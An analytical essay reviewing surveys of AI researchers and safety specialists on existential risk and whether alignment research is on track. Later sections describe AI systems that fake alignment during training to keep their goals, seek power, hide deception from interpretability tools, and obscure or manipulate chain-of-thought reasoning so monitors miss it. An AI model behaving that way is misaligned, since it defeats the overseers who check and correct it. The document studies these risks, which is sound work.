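The reverse is just as possible. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it and so pick up the vocabulary, while people who find the subject far-fetched don't bother. Similarly, people who can define astrological terms are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but teaching an astronomer the terms wouldn't make them believe in it.

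A single survey can't separate the two, because both can produce exactly the same answers. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers know a term and 15 of those are worried, while 40 of the 80 who don't know it are worried. There are at least two ways this could have happened:

- Half of all 100 were worried at the start. Twenty of them, ten worried and ten not, happened to take a course on alignment, and it persuaded five of the ten who weren't worried.
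- The same 55 people were worried all along, and the course persuaded nobody. Fifteen of the 55 chose to take it (27%), compared with five of the other 45 (11%).

Field measured familiarity and concern at the same time, so the data can't establish which came first. A third factor could also produce both. A researcher who thinks AGI is near has more reason to read about alignment and more reason to worry, even if the reading has no effect on concern. The London survey found a link between believing in AGI and fearing existential risk, which fits this explanation.

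In an experiment within the study, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four texts: a piece by Russell on alignment, an older warning by Bill Joy about several technologies, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and it was similar for all four texts.

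This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge creates concern. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, comparing answers after the reading would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Spending five minutes on an excerpt is also very different from knowing a field. Half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs after a full conversation, but there was no comparison group, and the effect could have been in either direction.

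The larger samples suggest a modest link between knowledge and concern. About 64% of Gates's interviewees who had heard of alignment called the first argument valid, compared with about 53% of those who hadn't, a gap that could be due to chance. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for an extinction-level outcome, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Whether knowledge raises concern or concern leads people to learn more, a lack of knowledge explains only a small part of the disagreement.

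Following the same people over several years would show whether they learned the ideas before or after they became worried. A better test would be to recruit more volunteers than an alignment course has room for, admit some by lottery, and survey everyone a year later. Worried people might still be more likely to volunteer, but the lottery would spread them roughly evenly between those who took the course and those who didn't.

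### Are published researchers experts on alignment?

Grace and colleagues call their respondents "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Whether they are also experts on alignment depends on the question.

Machine-learning researchers are well placed to say how current systems fail and how hard it is to make a system do what its designers want, since they deal with such failures in their own work. They can reasonably compare the difficulty of alignment with that of other AI problems because they know those other problems well, though many know alignment only from the passage they read in the survey. They are poorly placed to judge whether alignment research is on course. For example, 58% of Field's respondents had at most heard the term "scalable oversight", so they can't say whether work on it is going well. The chance of human extinction also depends on politics and on how companies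 behave, and a career in machine learning is little preparation for forecasting either.

Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says that a specialist in computer vision isn't necessarily an expert on AI safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. The warning is fair, but the comparison works only if alignment research is as well established as cybersecurity. A security expert can prove a developer wrong by breaking into the program. If parts of alignment theory turn out to be wrong, a researcher who never learned those parts has missed little, and may even judge more clearly than someone who built a career on them.

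The safety specialists in Field's sample knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts than the other respondents. Many safety specialists also chose the work because they were already worried about AI. Neither group is trained in the part of alignment that concerns what people want. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports that AI researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay no attention to social science research.

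O'Donovan and colleagues draw on a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed, and they say their survey supports this for AI. But their survey shows that researchers disagree with each other, which is different from each researcher being uncertain. Researchers would also disagree if some were sure of disaster and the rest were sure of success.

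Survey teams could do more to check whether respondents know alignment research. AI Impacts asks how much respondents have thought about smarter-than-human machines, and Field asked which terms they recognize, but both rely on self-reports. A few factual questions, such as what a well-known experiment found, would take a minute or two and would let readers compare the views of respondents who know the research with those of respondents who don't.

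## What safety specialists said about the chance that alignment fails

Safety specialists put the chance of disaster well above the 5% median that published researchers gave in 2023. Their medians in three surveys between 2020 and 2026 ranged from 10% to 30%. But the three teams asked about different disasters, and only Rob Bensinger, in 2021, asked directly about AI systems that don't do what people want.

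### Bensinger's two questions

Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning about AI. In May 2021 he sent a short survey to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed it to colleagues working on long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports about 117 recipients. This is a rough count because OpenAI's contact posted the survey in a chat channel of 85 people and guessed how many of them worked on those topics. Forty-four people replied (about 38%), and none named DeepMind as their employer.

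Respondents gave the probability that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been" as a result of each of these:

- "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" (the research question)
- "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" (the misalignment question)

The median answer was 20% on the research question and 30% on the misalignment question, and the means were about 30% and 40%. The answers Bensinger quotes range from about 2% on both questions to 98% on the first and 96% on the second.

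Much of the spread on the misalignment question follows employers, as Bensinger's later breakdown shows:

| Respondents | Number | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Other named employers | 22 | 26% | 28% |
| No employer given | 17 | 35% | 45% |
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 40% |

Without the five people known to work at MIRI, the overall mean would be about 35%. One reader, who posted a forecast under *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* before the results came out, expected MIRI staff to average about 50%, which was too low. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10% probability to a claim much like the research question. Only 11 of the 19 who qualified did so (58%), or 10 of 15 if only technical researchers count. Bensinger thinks opinion in the field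 had probably shifted since 2017, but also that his prediction was too confident.

The misalignment question is close to what alignment failure ordinarily means. The research question is odder, because respondents had to compare the real future with one in which civilization makes an enormous effort on the technical problem. Bensinger's example of such an effort was ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years as computer emulations of human brains, well before AGI arrives.

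A low answer to the research question can therefore come from opposite beliefs. If failed alignment always ruins the future and nothing else matters, the answer is the chance of failure with the effort people will really make, minus the chance with the enormous effort. These numbers are invented:

| Belief about alignment | Fails with real effort | Fails with enormous effort | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
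| Easy | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Hard but solvable | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Nearly impossible | 90% | 86% | 4% |

Some real respondents had reasons of this kind. One who answered 26% and 66% said that developers might not use a solution, that developers who did might lose out to competitors, or that a solution might not exist. Another answered 20% and 90% because technical research seemed necessary but far from enough. The reader who forecast the results doubted that the thought experiment made sense. This reader argued that so many researchers with so much time would soon find that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical, and would turn to moral philosophy and political science.

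The wording of the outcome was also vague. A wonderful future could still be drastically worse than the best one possible, and one respondent wrote that counting such cases would raise the answer. Another answered 50% to the misalignment question but said the figure would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. That 35-point difference is larger than the difference between the two questions' medians.

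### Which catastrophes specialists expected

Not all specialists who fear AI fear misalignment. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to take a survey, published as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied. That 56% response rate is far higher than that of any AI Impacts survey.

They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Respondents then said how likely it was that each of these had happened:

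- One AI system with hostile goals quickly became capable of taking over the world.
- Several AI systems learned in training to seek influence, and people lost control of them once they were capable enough.
- AI systems pursued goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and people lost some of their influence over the future for good.
- Advances in AI led to a war between humans or made one much worse.
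- Somebody misused AI on purpose.

The medians for these five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" got 20%, although few people had written about them. The first three scenarios in the list are kinds of misalignment. The median respondent in 2020 thought that if AI ruined the future, there was a 50% chance that one of these three would be the cause.

Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents were also unsure of their own estimates, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

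The same respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. Surprisingly, this median is lower than the 30% in Bensinger's survey, even though the question here covered war and misuse as well as misalignment. The larger share of MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey (5 of the 27 people who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 here) explains some of the difference, but not all of it, because Bensinger's respondents from other named employers still had a median of 26%. The answer format may also have contributed, because Carlier and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made small numbers look normal.

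In the forum discussion of the scenario survey, a commenter objected that its definition of catastrophe covers both using AI too much and using it too little, so a future in which humanity never gets the benefits of AI would count. The survey team defended including both because people could avoid either by making better decisions about AI, but conceded that the instructions should have made this clear.

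### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security answered questions about the chance of disaster and where the field should put its effort. The Centre for Effective Altruism holds this small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. The published results cover 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers shared.

The safety specialists' median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

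The 25% estimate covers several kinds of disaster, and misalignment is only one possible cause. The question didn't mention AI, so respondents could have included nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and at least one had in mind nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if people as they exist today are gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

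The organizers asked whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to each kind of risk, and scored the answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeovers by people using AI, such as a permanent dictatorship, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on them. Work on making the long-term future go well, beyond avoiding disaster, scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

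The negative score came almost entirely from people who expect AGI later. Those who gave it even odds of arriving by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while the rest leaned clearly toward less. Respondents also chose, from a list of fourteen areas, up to three that most need significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy work ranked near the top, and technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15%.

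Attendees were judging the next unit of effort, given what the field already does, so their answers don't show that they think alignment is nearly solved. Suppose the field spends 60 units on misaligned AI and 5 on dictatorship, and an attendee would prefer 50 and 15. That attendee should answer "less" for misaligned AI while still wanting it to get over three times as much as dictatorship. One critic added that some attendees probably assumed a fixed budget while others voted for more of almost everything, which makes the averages hard to interpret.

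### Worried people join the field

One objection to all three surveys is that people become safety specialists because they're already worried about AI, so they would give high estimates even if their work had taught them nothing.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who look into the arguments, 550 put the risk at 1%, 250 at 5%, 150 at 20% and 50 at 50%, so the median is 1% and the mean is 7.3%. Nobody from the 1% group takes a job in AI safety, but 10 people from the 5% group, 30 from the 20% group and 20 from the 50% group do. These 60 specialists have a median of 20% and a mean of 27.5%, much like Bensinger's results, even though nobody changed their mind.

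The same self-selection can happen within the field. People who already expect disaster have more reason to apply to MIRI than to OpenAI, which may be why the average estimate at MIRI was so much higher.

Long arguments also filter out people who disagree with them. Suppose the case for AI risk has five steps, and at each step a fifth of the remaining listeners reject it and leave. About 33 out of 100 would reach the end. They could truthfully say that everyone who followed the whole argument accepts it, and that four out of five people who considered any given step accepted it, even though two thirds of the audience left unconvinced. This would happen whether the argument was right or wrong.

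Similar gaps appeared before the field's recent growth. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–2014 survey of AI experts by Müller and Bostrom. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at about 7%. Alexander suspected that even these figures were too high, because the least speculative people might find the subject stupid and not reply.

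Invitations further narrowed who answered the summit poll. A critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, had given them memos by central figures in that cluster, and had then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic estimated that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter named five schools of thought that care about these risks, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

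An organizer accepted the point about who was invited but doubted that the memos had much effect, because many attendees probably answered before reading them. That doubt seems right for the risk estimates, which people in this field have usually thought about for years. It is less convincing for the priorities, because several popular memos argued for more work on dictatorship, and that was the top priority in the results.

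The best reply to the selection objection is that specialists also know the most about the problem. Patients are right to ask cardiologists about chest pain, even though cardiologists presumably chose their field because they thought heart disease was important. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field found that knowledge and concern tend to go together, which offers this reply some support.

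But Field also found that respondents' opinions clustered around two views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The two groups differed on risk, on whether people could switch a system off, and on when to build AGI. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 for agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. These opinions seem to reflect a general outlook that people bring to the subject at least as much as what they have learned from it.

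Knowing the arguments doesn't always lead to concern. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviews the leading defences of the claim that capable systems will tend to seek power and concludes that none establishes a version of it strong enough to support the case for human disempowerment.

There is better evidence that specialists learn from their work. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents to the scenario survey had lowered their probability that a single hostile AI would take over the world. That would be unexpected from people who only wanted their fears confirmed. But some may have come to see other catastrophes as more likely, without becoming less worried overall.

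Critics also argue that safety researchers have a financial interest in the risk being taken seriously, since they would lose their jobs if it turned out to be tiny. AI companies have a much larger financial interest in calling it tiny, so this argument can be used against either side. Selection may also partly explain why superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, give much lower numbers, since forecasters who become alarmed about AI may leave to work on safety while the calmer ones stay.

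Specialists' estimates are therefore probably higher than those an equally informed but unselected group would give. Nobody knows how much higher, because no such group exists. The people who study the subject in depth are mostly those who already found it worrying. The reply that specialists know more is stronger for their reasons than for their numbers, because an outsider can check an argument without having to trust the estimate. It would also be stronger if specialists agreed more, but the people at the summit gave answers between 5% and 95% after years of work on the same problem.

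### Why a risk estimate is not a difficulty estimate

Even a perfectly unbiased estimate of the risk wouldn't reveal how hard specialists think alignment is. For a disaster caused by misaligned AI, the risk has at least three parts:

P(disaster) = P(built) × P(misaligned, if built) × P(disaster, if misaligned)

Take two respondents who both say 10%:

| | Built | Misaligned, if built | Disaster, if misaligned | Risk |
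| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Ben | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10% |

Anna and Ben give the same answer in a survey of risk, but Anna thinks misalignment is four times as likely as Ben does. She thinks people may never build such AI, and may recover if it is misaligned. Ben is sure that people will build it and that one failure would be fatal, but he thinks developers have a 90% chance of getting alignment right.

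In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein divide the risk into two premises: that AI systems become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they destroy humanity. The first could fail because progress stalls or governments ban the research, and the second because powerful systems have harmless goals or people catch the dangerous ones in time. Only harmless goals would count as successful alignment in the strict sense, so someone can be optimistic about humanity's survival while expecting alignment to fail.

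Real people differ in the way that Anna and Ben do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, and Open Philanthropy asked a mixed group of philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review the report. One step, "alignment difficulty", is the claim that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems which do but still look attractive to use. These are some of the answers:

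| Person | Advanced AI feasible by 2070 | Alignment difficulty | Overall risk by 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 65% | 75% | 30% |

Wallace and the software engineer both estimated the risk at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace mainly doubted that the technology would exist in time. The engineer thought that it almost certainly would and that alignment was probably hard, but gave only a 10% chance that the failures would do very serious damage, because smaller accidents would warn people first. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith agreed about alignment, but their risk estimates differed by a factor of ten.

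The chance of misalignment also depends on how hard people try, so it's not quite a measure of difficulty. Suppose a careful company would fail at alignment 5% of the time and a careless one 60%, and each is equally likely to build the system first. The overall chance of failure is then 32.5%, even though the problem is fairly easy for anyone who takes it seriously. Nate Soares of MIRI, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, put the overall risk above 77% and made a similar point. Soares expected society to respond so incompetently that people could fail at alignment even if it weren't very hard.

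Splitting the risk into steps can make the estimate too low. People rarely call any step certain, and small doubts compound. Six steps at 90% each come to 53%, even if the person would have said 80% when asked directly. The steps may also leave out some routes to disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave answers that multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Both Soares and Kokotajlo raised this worry about long chains of steps. With three factors the problem is smaller but remains.

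Specialists have argued about whether to quote single numbers at all. In a 2025 forum discussion, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, one commenter complained that "p(doom)", the popular name for such an estimate, could refer to AI takeover, extinction, or the loss of all value in the future, and that these have quite different probabilities. Another pointed out that two people who quote the same figure tend to assume they agree, whereas before they at least knew they couldn't tell whether they did.

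The post under discussion recommends separating the chance of doom if people build advanced AI under present conditions from the chance of doom overall. A commenter objected that developers won't build superintelligence with present techniques, so people would quote an answer about a situation that never arises. The commenter preferred to estimate the risk under stated assumptions, such as that the leading company is three years ahead of its rivals, or that the AI is secretly scheming against its developers. Of the three surveys, the 2020 one came closest to this, with a question about the risk if people who share the ideas of effective altruism and related movements put no more money or work into AI safety and governance.

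## What safety specialists said about whether alignment research is on track

In spring 2024, about 125 alignment researchers rated the statement that their field is on track to solve alignment, and they generally disagreed with it. No later survey with published results seems to have asked specialists the same question. Newer surveys asked which research deserves funding or whether a particular method will work. The best evidence on overall progress in 2026 is what individual researchers have said in public, and they disagree with one another.

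### The 2024 survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research program, ran the survey. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) say in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that they recruited almost all respondents by posting on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. AE Studio promised to donate $40 to AI safety organizations for each eligible respondent. The donations it lists total $3,720, enough for 93 people, so there may have been fewer than 125 eligible respondents.

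Anyone who saw the post could answer, so the survey has no response rate. Respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organization. But most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for at least two years. Berg and colleagues report that stricter rules about who counted as a respondent didn't change the main results.

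Respondents rated the statement "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Berg and colleagues show the answers in a chart but give no percentages in the text. They write only that researchers "generally" do not believe the statement, which could mean that 55% disagreed or that 90% did.

The statement is also vague enough that two people with identical forecasts could answer differently. Suppose both see a 70% chance that researchers solve alignment in time. One could agree because success is more likely than not, while the other could disagree because a 30% chance of failure is too high to call the research on track. The statement as quoted also has no deadline, but Berg and colleagues summarize the result as a view that research won't solve alignment before AGI arrives. A researcher who expects AGI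 in 2035 and a solution in 2060 would agree with both the statement and that pessimistic summary.

Respondents also generally doubted that current research covers the plausible approaches to alignment well. If there are ten equally plausible approaches, only one works, and the field is studying four, there is a 60% chance that nobody is working on the right one. Poor coverage would matter less if those four were much more promising than the other six.

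When rating research directions, respondents were most excited about evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside them. Practical ways of training today's models to behave, such as removing deception, came next. Respondents were less keen on plans to have AI solve alignment, and least keen on theory, including work on provably safe designs.

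AE Studio specializes in neglected approaches, and it says the results support pursuing more of them. The answers on coverage support that, but the answers on whether the field is on track don't by themselves. Someone who thinks the field is behind might prefer to put more people on evaluations or to slow AI down, and roughly two thirds of respondents seemed to favor slowing it down. The ranking is evidence against pursuing more neglected approaches, since AE Studio says the ones it favors would probably count as theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because the results come quickly and bring prestige. That may be right, but the survey didn't test it, and they don't look for a similar bias behind the answers they agree with. They disclose their interest, and they published the anonymized data so that others can check.

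### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Like the 2022 survey of language researchers, this was a metasurvey, in which respondents guessed the views of the alignment community as a whole. They guessed their colleagues' ranking of research directions well but got several other guesses wrong.

| Topic | Respondents' own view | Their guess about colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most promising research | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | About the same |
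| Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment are mutually exclusive | Mostly disagree | Mostly agree |
| AGI within five years | Mostly don't expect it | Mostly expect it |
| Alignment should be more multidisciplinary | More than 55% agree | Lukewarm |
| High intelligence matters most for having an impact | A minority view | About 2.5 times as common as it was |

Researchers can see which directions are popular from papers, grants and job advertisements, which probably explains why they guessed the ranking well. It's harder to see how many people don't expect AGI soon, because those people have less reason to write about it. If 30% of a community expect AGI within five years and post about it ten times as often as everyone else, they write 81% of the posts on the subject, and a reader who judges opinion by the posts will think they are a large majority.

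Another possible explanation is that respondents were guessing about the whole community, but Berg and colleagues could compare the guesses only with the answers of people who took the survey. If senior researchers expect AGI soon but ignored a forum post, some of the guesses may have been more accurate than they look.

Mistakes like these could make researchers fear criticism and drop useful alignment projects that might also make AI more capable. They are also a reason to be careful when a researcher tells a journalist what "the field" thinks, because even insiders who know the research well can be wrong about that.

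### Which research experts would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers where extra money would do the most good. It listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, a field that includes alignment but also subjects such as data center security. Of the 515 researchers invited, most of whom had published in those areas, 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025.

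Respondents rated their agreement with two claims about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra investment over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements".

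O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two averages to get a score they call *promise*, which can't exceed 25. For oversight and monitoring of AI agents, nine people's ratings averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, so the score is 19.7. Multiplying penalizes uneven ratings, so an area rated 5 and 1 scores 5, while one rated 3 and 3 scores 9.

Only 76 areas got at least three ratings on each question. The table shows the top four, the bottom three, and some of the areas closest to alignment, with the number of ratings in brackets.

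| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing whether models deceive, scheme, persuade people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
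| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 22 | Creating misaligned models in order to study them | 4.07 (14) | 3.86 (14) | 15.70 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
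| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 74 | Why oversized models can still do well on new data | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | How training algorithms favor some solutions over others | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | How training finds its way to low-error solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Measuring dangerous abilities and behavior ranks above most methods for preventing them, and the three lowest-ranked areas all concern the theory of how neural networks learn. The AE Studio survey found broadly the same order of preference, although the two teams divided the field differently.

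Debate and iterated distillation and amplification are both attempts at scalable oversight. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, who only has to decide which argument is better. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person solves a hard problem with the help of many copies of a model, developers train a new model to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. Respondents thought both were important, but were less confident about what $10 million and two years could achieve. A method that needs ten years would do badly on that question even if it were the most promising in the long run.

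Individual ranks mean very little. Four people rated control mechanisms for untrusted models, which are safeguards meant to work even if an AI system is trying to get around them. If one of them had rated the area's importance two points lower, its average importance would have been 3.5 and its promise score 14.9, moving it from 15th place to a tie for 29th. Eight of the top 15 areas, including the one in first place, have no more than four ratings on either question.

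Different people also rated different areas, since O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to stick to subjects they knew. A gap between two areas may therefore partly reflect one group of specialists rating more generously than another. The scale measures how strongly people agree, not how large they think the effect would be. Someone certain that two areas would each cut the risk significantly would give both a 5, even if they expected one to cut it ten times as much. The broad pattern is more reliable than the ranks because it holds across many areas. It also fits the five areas where O'Brien and colleagues report the strongest agreement, all of which involve evaluation, monitoring or detection.

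The detailed results also suggest that "interpretability" is too broad a label. Validating and applying interpretability methods was one of those five areas. But feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the concepts and mechanisms inside a model, had seven raters whose disagreement about its importance was among the widest in the survey. Ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 would produce the published average and spread.

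Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as broad optimism. That optimism is about what the next grant could achieve. It doesn't conflict with the 2024 result, because a researcher can be sure that $10 million would produce measurable progress on monitoring AI agents and still think the field as a whole will be far from ready when it needs to be.

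### Whether particular methods will work

In mid-2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which studies how to give AI systems compassion for all sentient beings, ran two rounds of online polls. Most of the poll statements were about animals, digital minds and extreme suffering, but a few were about alignment methods.

For the second round, CaML first polled a panel of 14 researchers privately and then opened the polls to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers cast 1,444 votes across 15 statements, or about 96 per statement. Most readers who voted (84%) agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behavior from mechanistic interpretability tools. The panel was close to evenly split on this statement, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5.

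One panelist expected trouble only if developers apply strong training pressure or let AI systems largely control the training of their successors. Training pressure can teach a model to hide deception. If developers penalize a model whenever a tool detects deceptive thoughts, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by becoming honest or by thinking in ways the tool can't read. Developers who use the tool only to check the model, and never to train it, don't create an incentive to hide deceptive thoughts.

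The 84% includes voters who thought the statement only slightly more likely than not, because CaML's instructions asked people to match the strength of their agreement to the probability they gave the statement. The result is also compatible with the enthusiasm for interpretability in 2024, since a tool that deceptive systems can sometimes evade might still catch many failures in systems that aren't deceptive.

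Howie Lempel, a commenter, criticized the panel's makeup. By his count, about five of the 14 members mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience, another focuses on astronomical suffering, and at least one more is unusually concerned with suffering, whereas nowhere near half of core alignment researchers work on such topics. CaML accepted this criticism. The skew most affects the results on animals and suffering, but it also makes the panel's near-even split on interpretability weak evidence of what interpretability researchers think.

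The "disagree" side of one first-round poll item included both pessimists and optimists about alignment. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked whether robust alignment requires steps during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Michael Dickens commented that he didn't expect any current approach to work and thought the real solution would look completely different. Brazilek replied that people with this view should disagree with the statement, as should people who think training after pretraining is enough.

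One CaML statement used the words "on track", but it was about research on preventing astronomical suffering. Only 3 of 73 voters agreed that this research was on track. One respondent said it was hard to tell because the work gives researchers so little feedback.

### Researchers who became more confident

Around the start of 2026, several well-known specialists said alignment was turning out easier than they had feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports on three of them.

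Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He gives two main reasons. The first is that models now learn to understand human values from their training text. In 2019 researchers could reasonably doubt that this would happen, because leading systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against themselves, without any human text. The second is that developers can get alignment wrong many times and learn from it. He doesn't expect any new model to be far enough ahead to seize control, because models are expensive to build, improve slowly during training, and have so far advanced smoothly from one to the next.

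In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He found current models more aligned than he had expected, and he is hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. He assumed no further progress on alignment in the new estimate, so his optimism doesn't depend on alignment research being on track.

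Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike doesn't think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He hopes they can manage the much easier task of building an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust to do it well. That AI could then work on the harder problem. Leike concedes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because today's models aren't really superhuman, and that alignment hasn't been solved just because it is solvable.

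### Researchers who said the field is not on course

Evan Hubinger said, in reply to a colleague's resignation, that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to get one. Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, quotes him as adding that the worry is about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself, which Anthropic now sees happening faster than it expected.

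Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), had set out the technical reasons ten months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but argues that developers have faced only the easy versions of the main problems.

One problem is how to oversee systems smarter than their overseers. People can still read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, and developers use those judgments to correct the model. Once the work is too complex for people to follow, developers will no longer have reliable judgments to correct it with.

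A model can also behave well in tests for bad reasons. Developers have already seen this, but they caught it because the models wrote down their reasoning openly and were bad at hiding it. Hubinger is most worried about training AI on long projects in the real world, such as running a company for years. A system that succeeds at this will usually have learned to gather money and influence. If it also has its own goals, it has a reason to look aligned until training ends, so that developers don't change those goals. At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that this kind of training would be catastrophic, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says developers have barely begun the training that would test this. Hubinger has become less worried about pretraining, which developers have tested thoroughly, and has lowered the estimate for it from 5–10% to 1–5%.

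Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned to new situations, so they have to rely on checking models. OpenAI's main check is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. This works best when training rewards only the result, since the model then has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning.

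The check, which is OpenAI's best way of confirming improvements in alignment, is getting less reliable for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, some of which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki says OpenAI's models became significantly better aligned over the same period, but he warns that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough.

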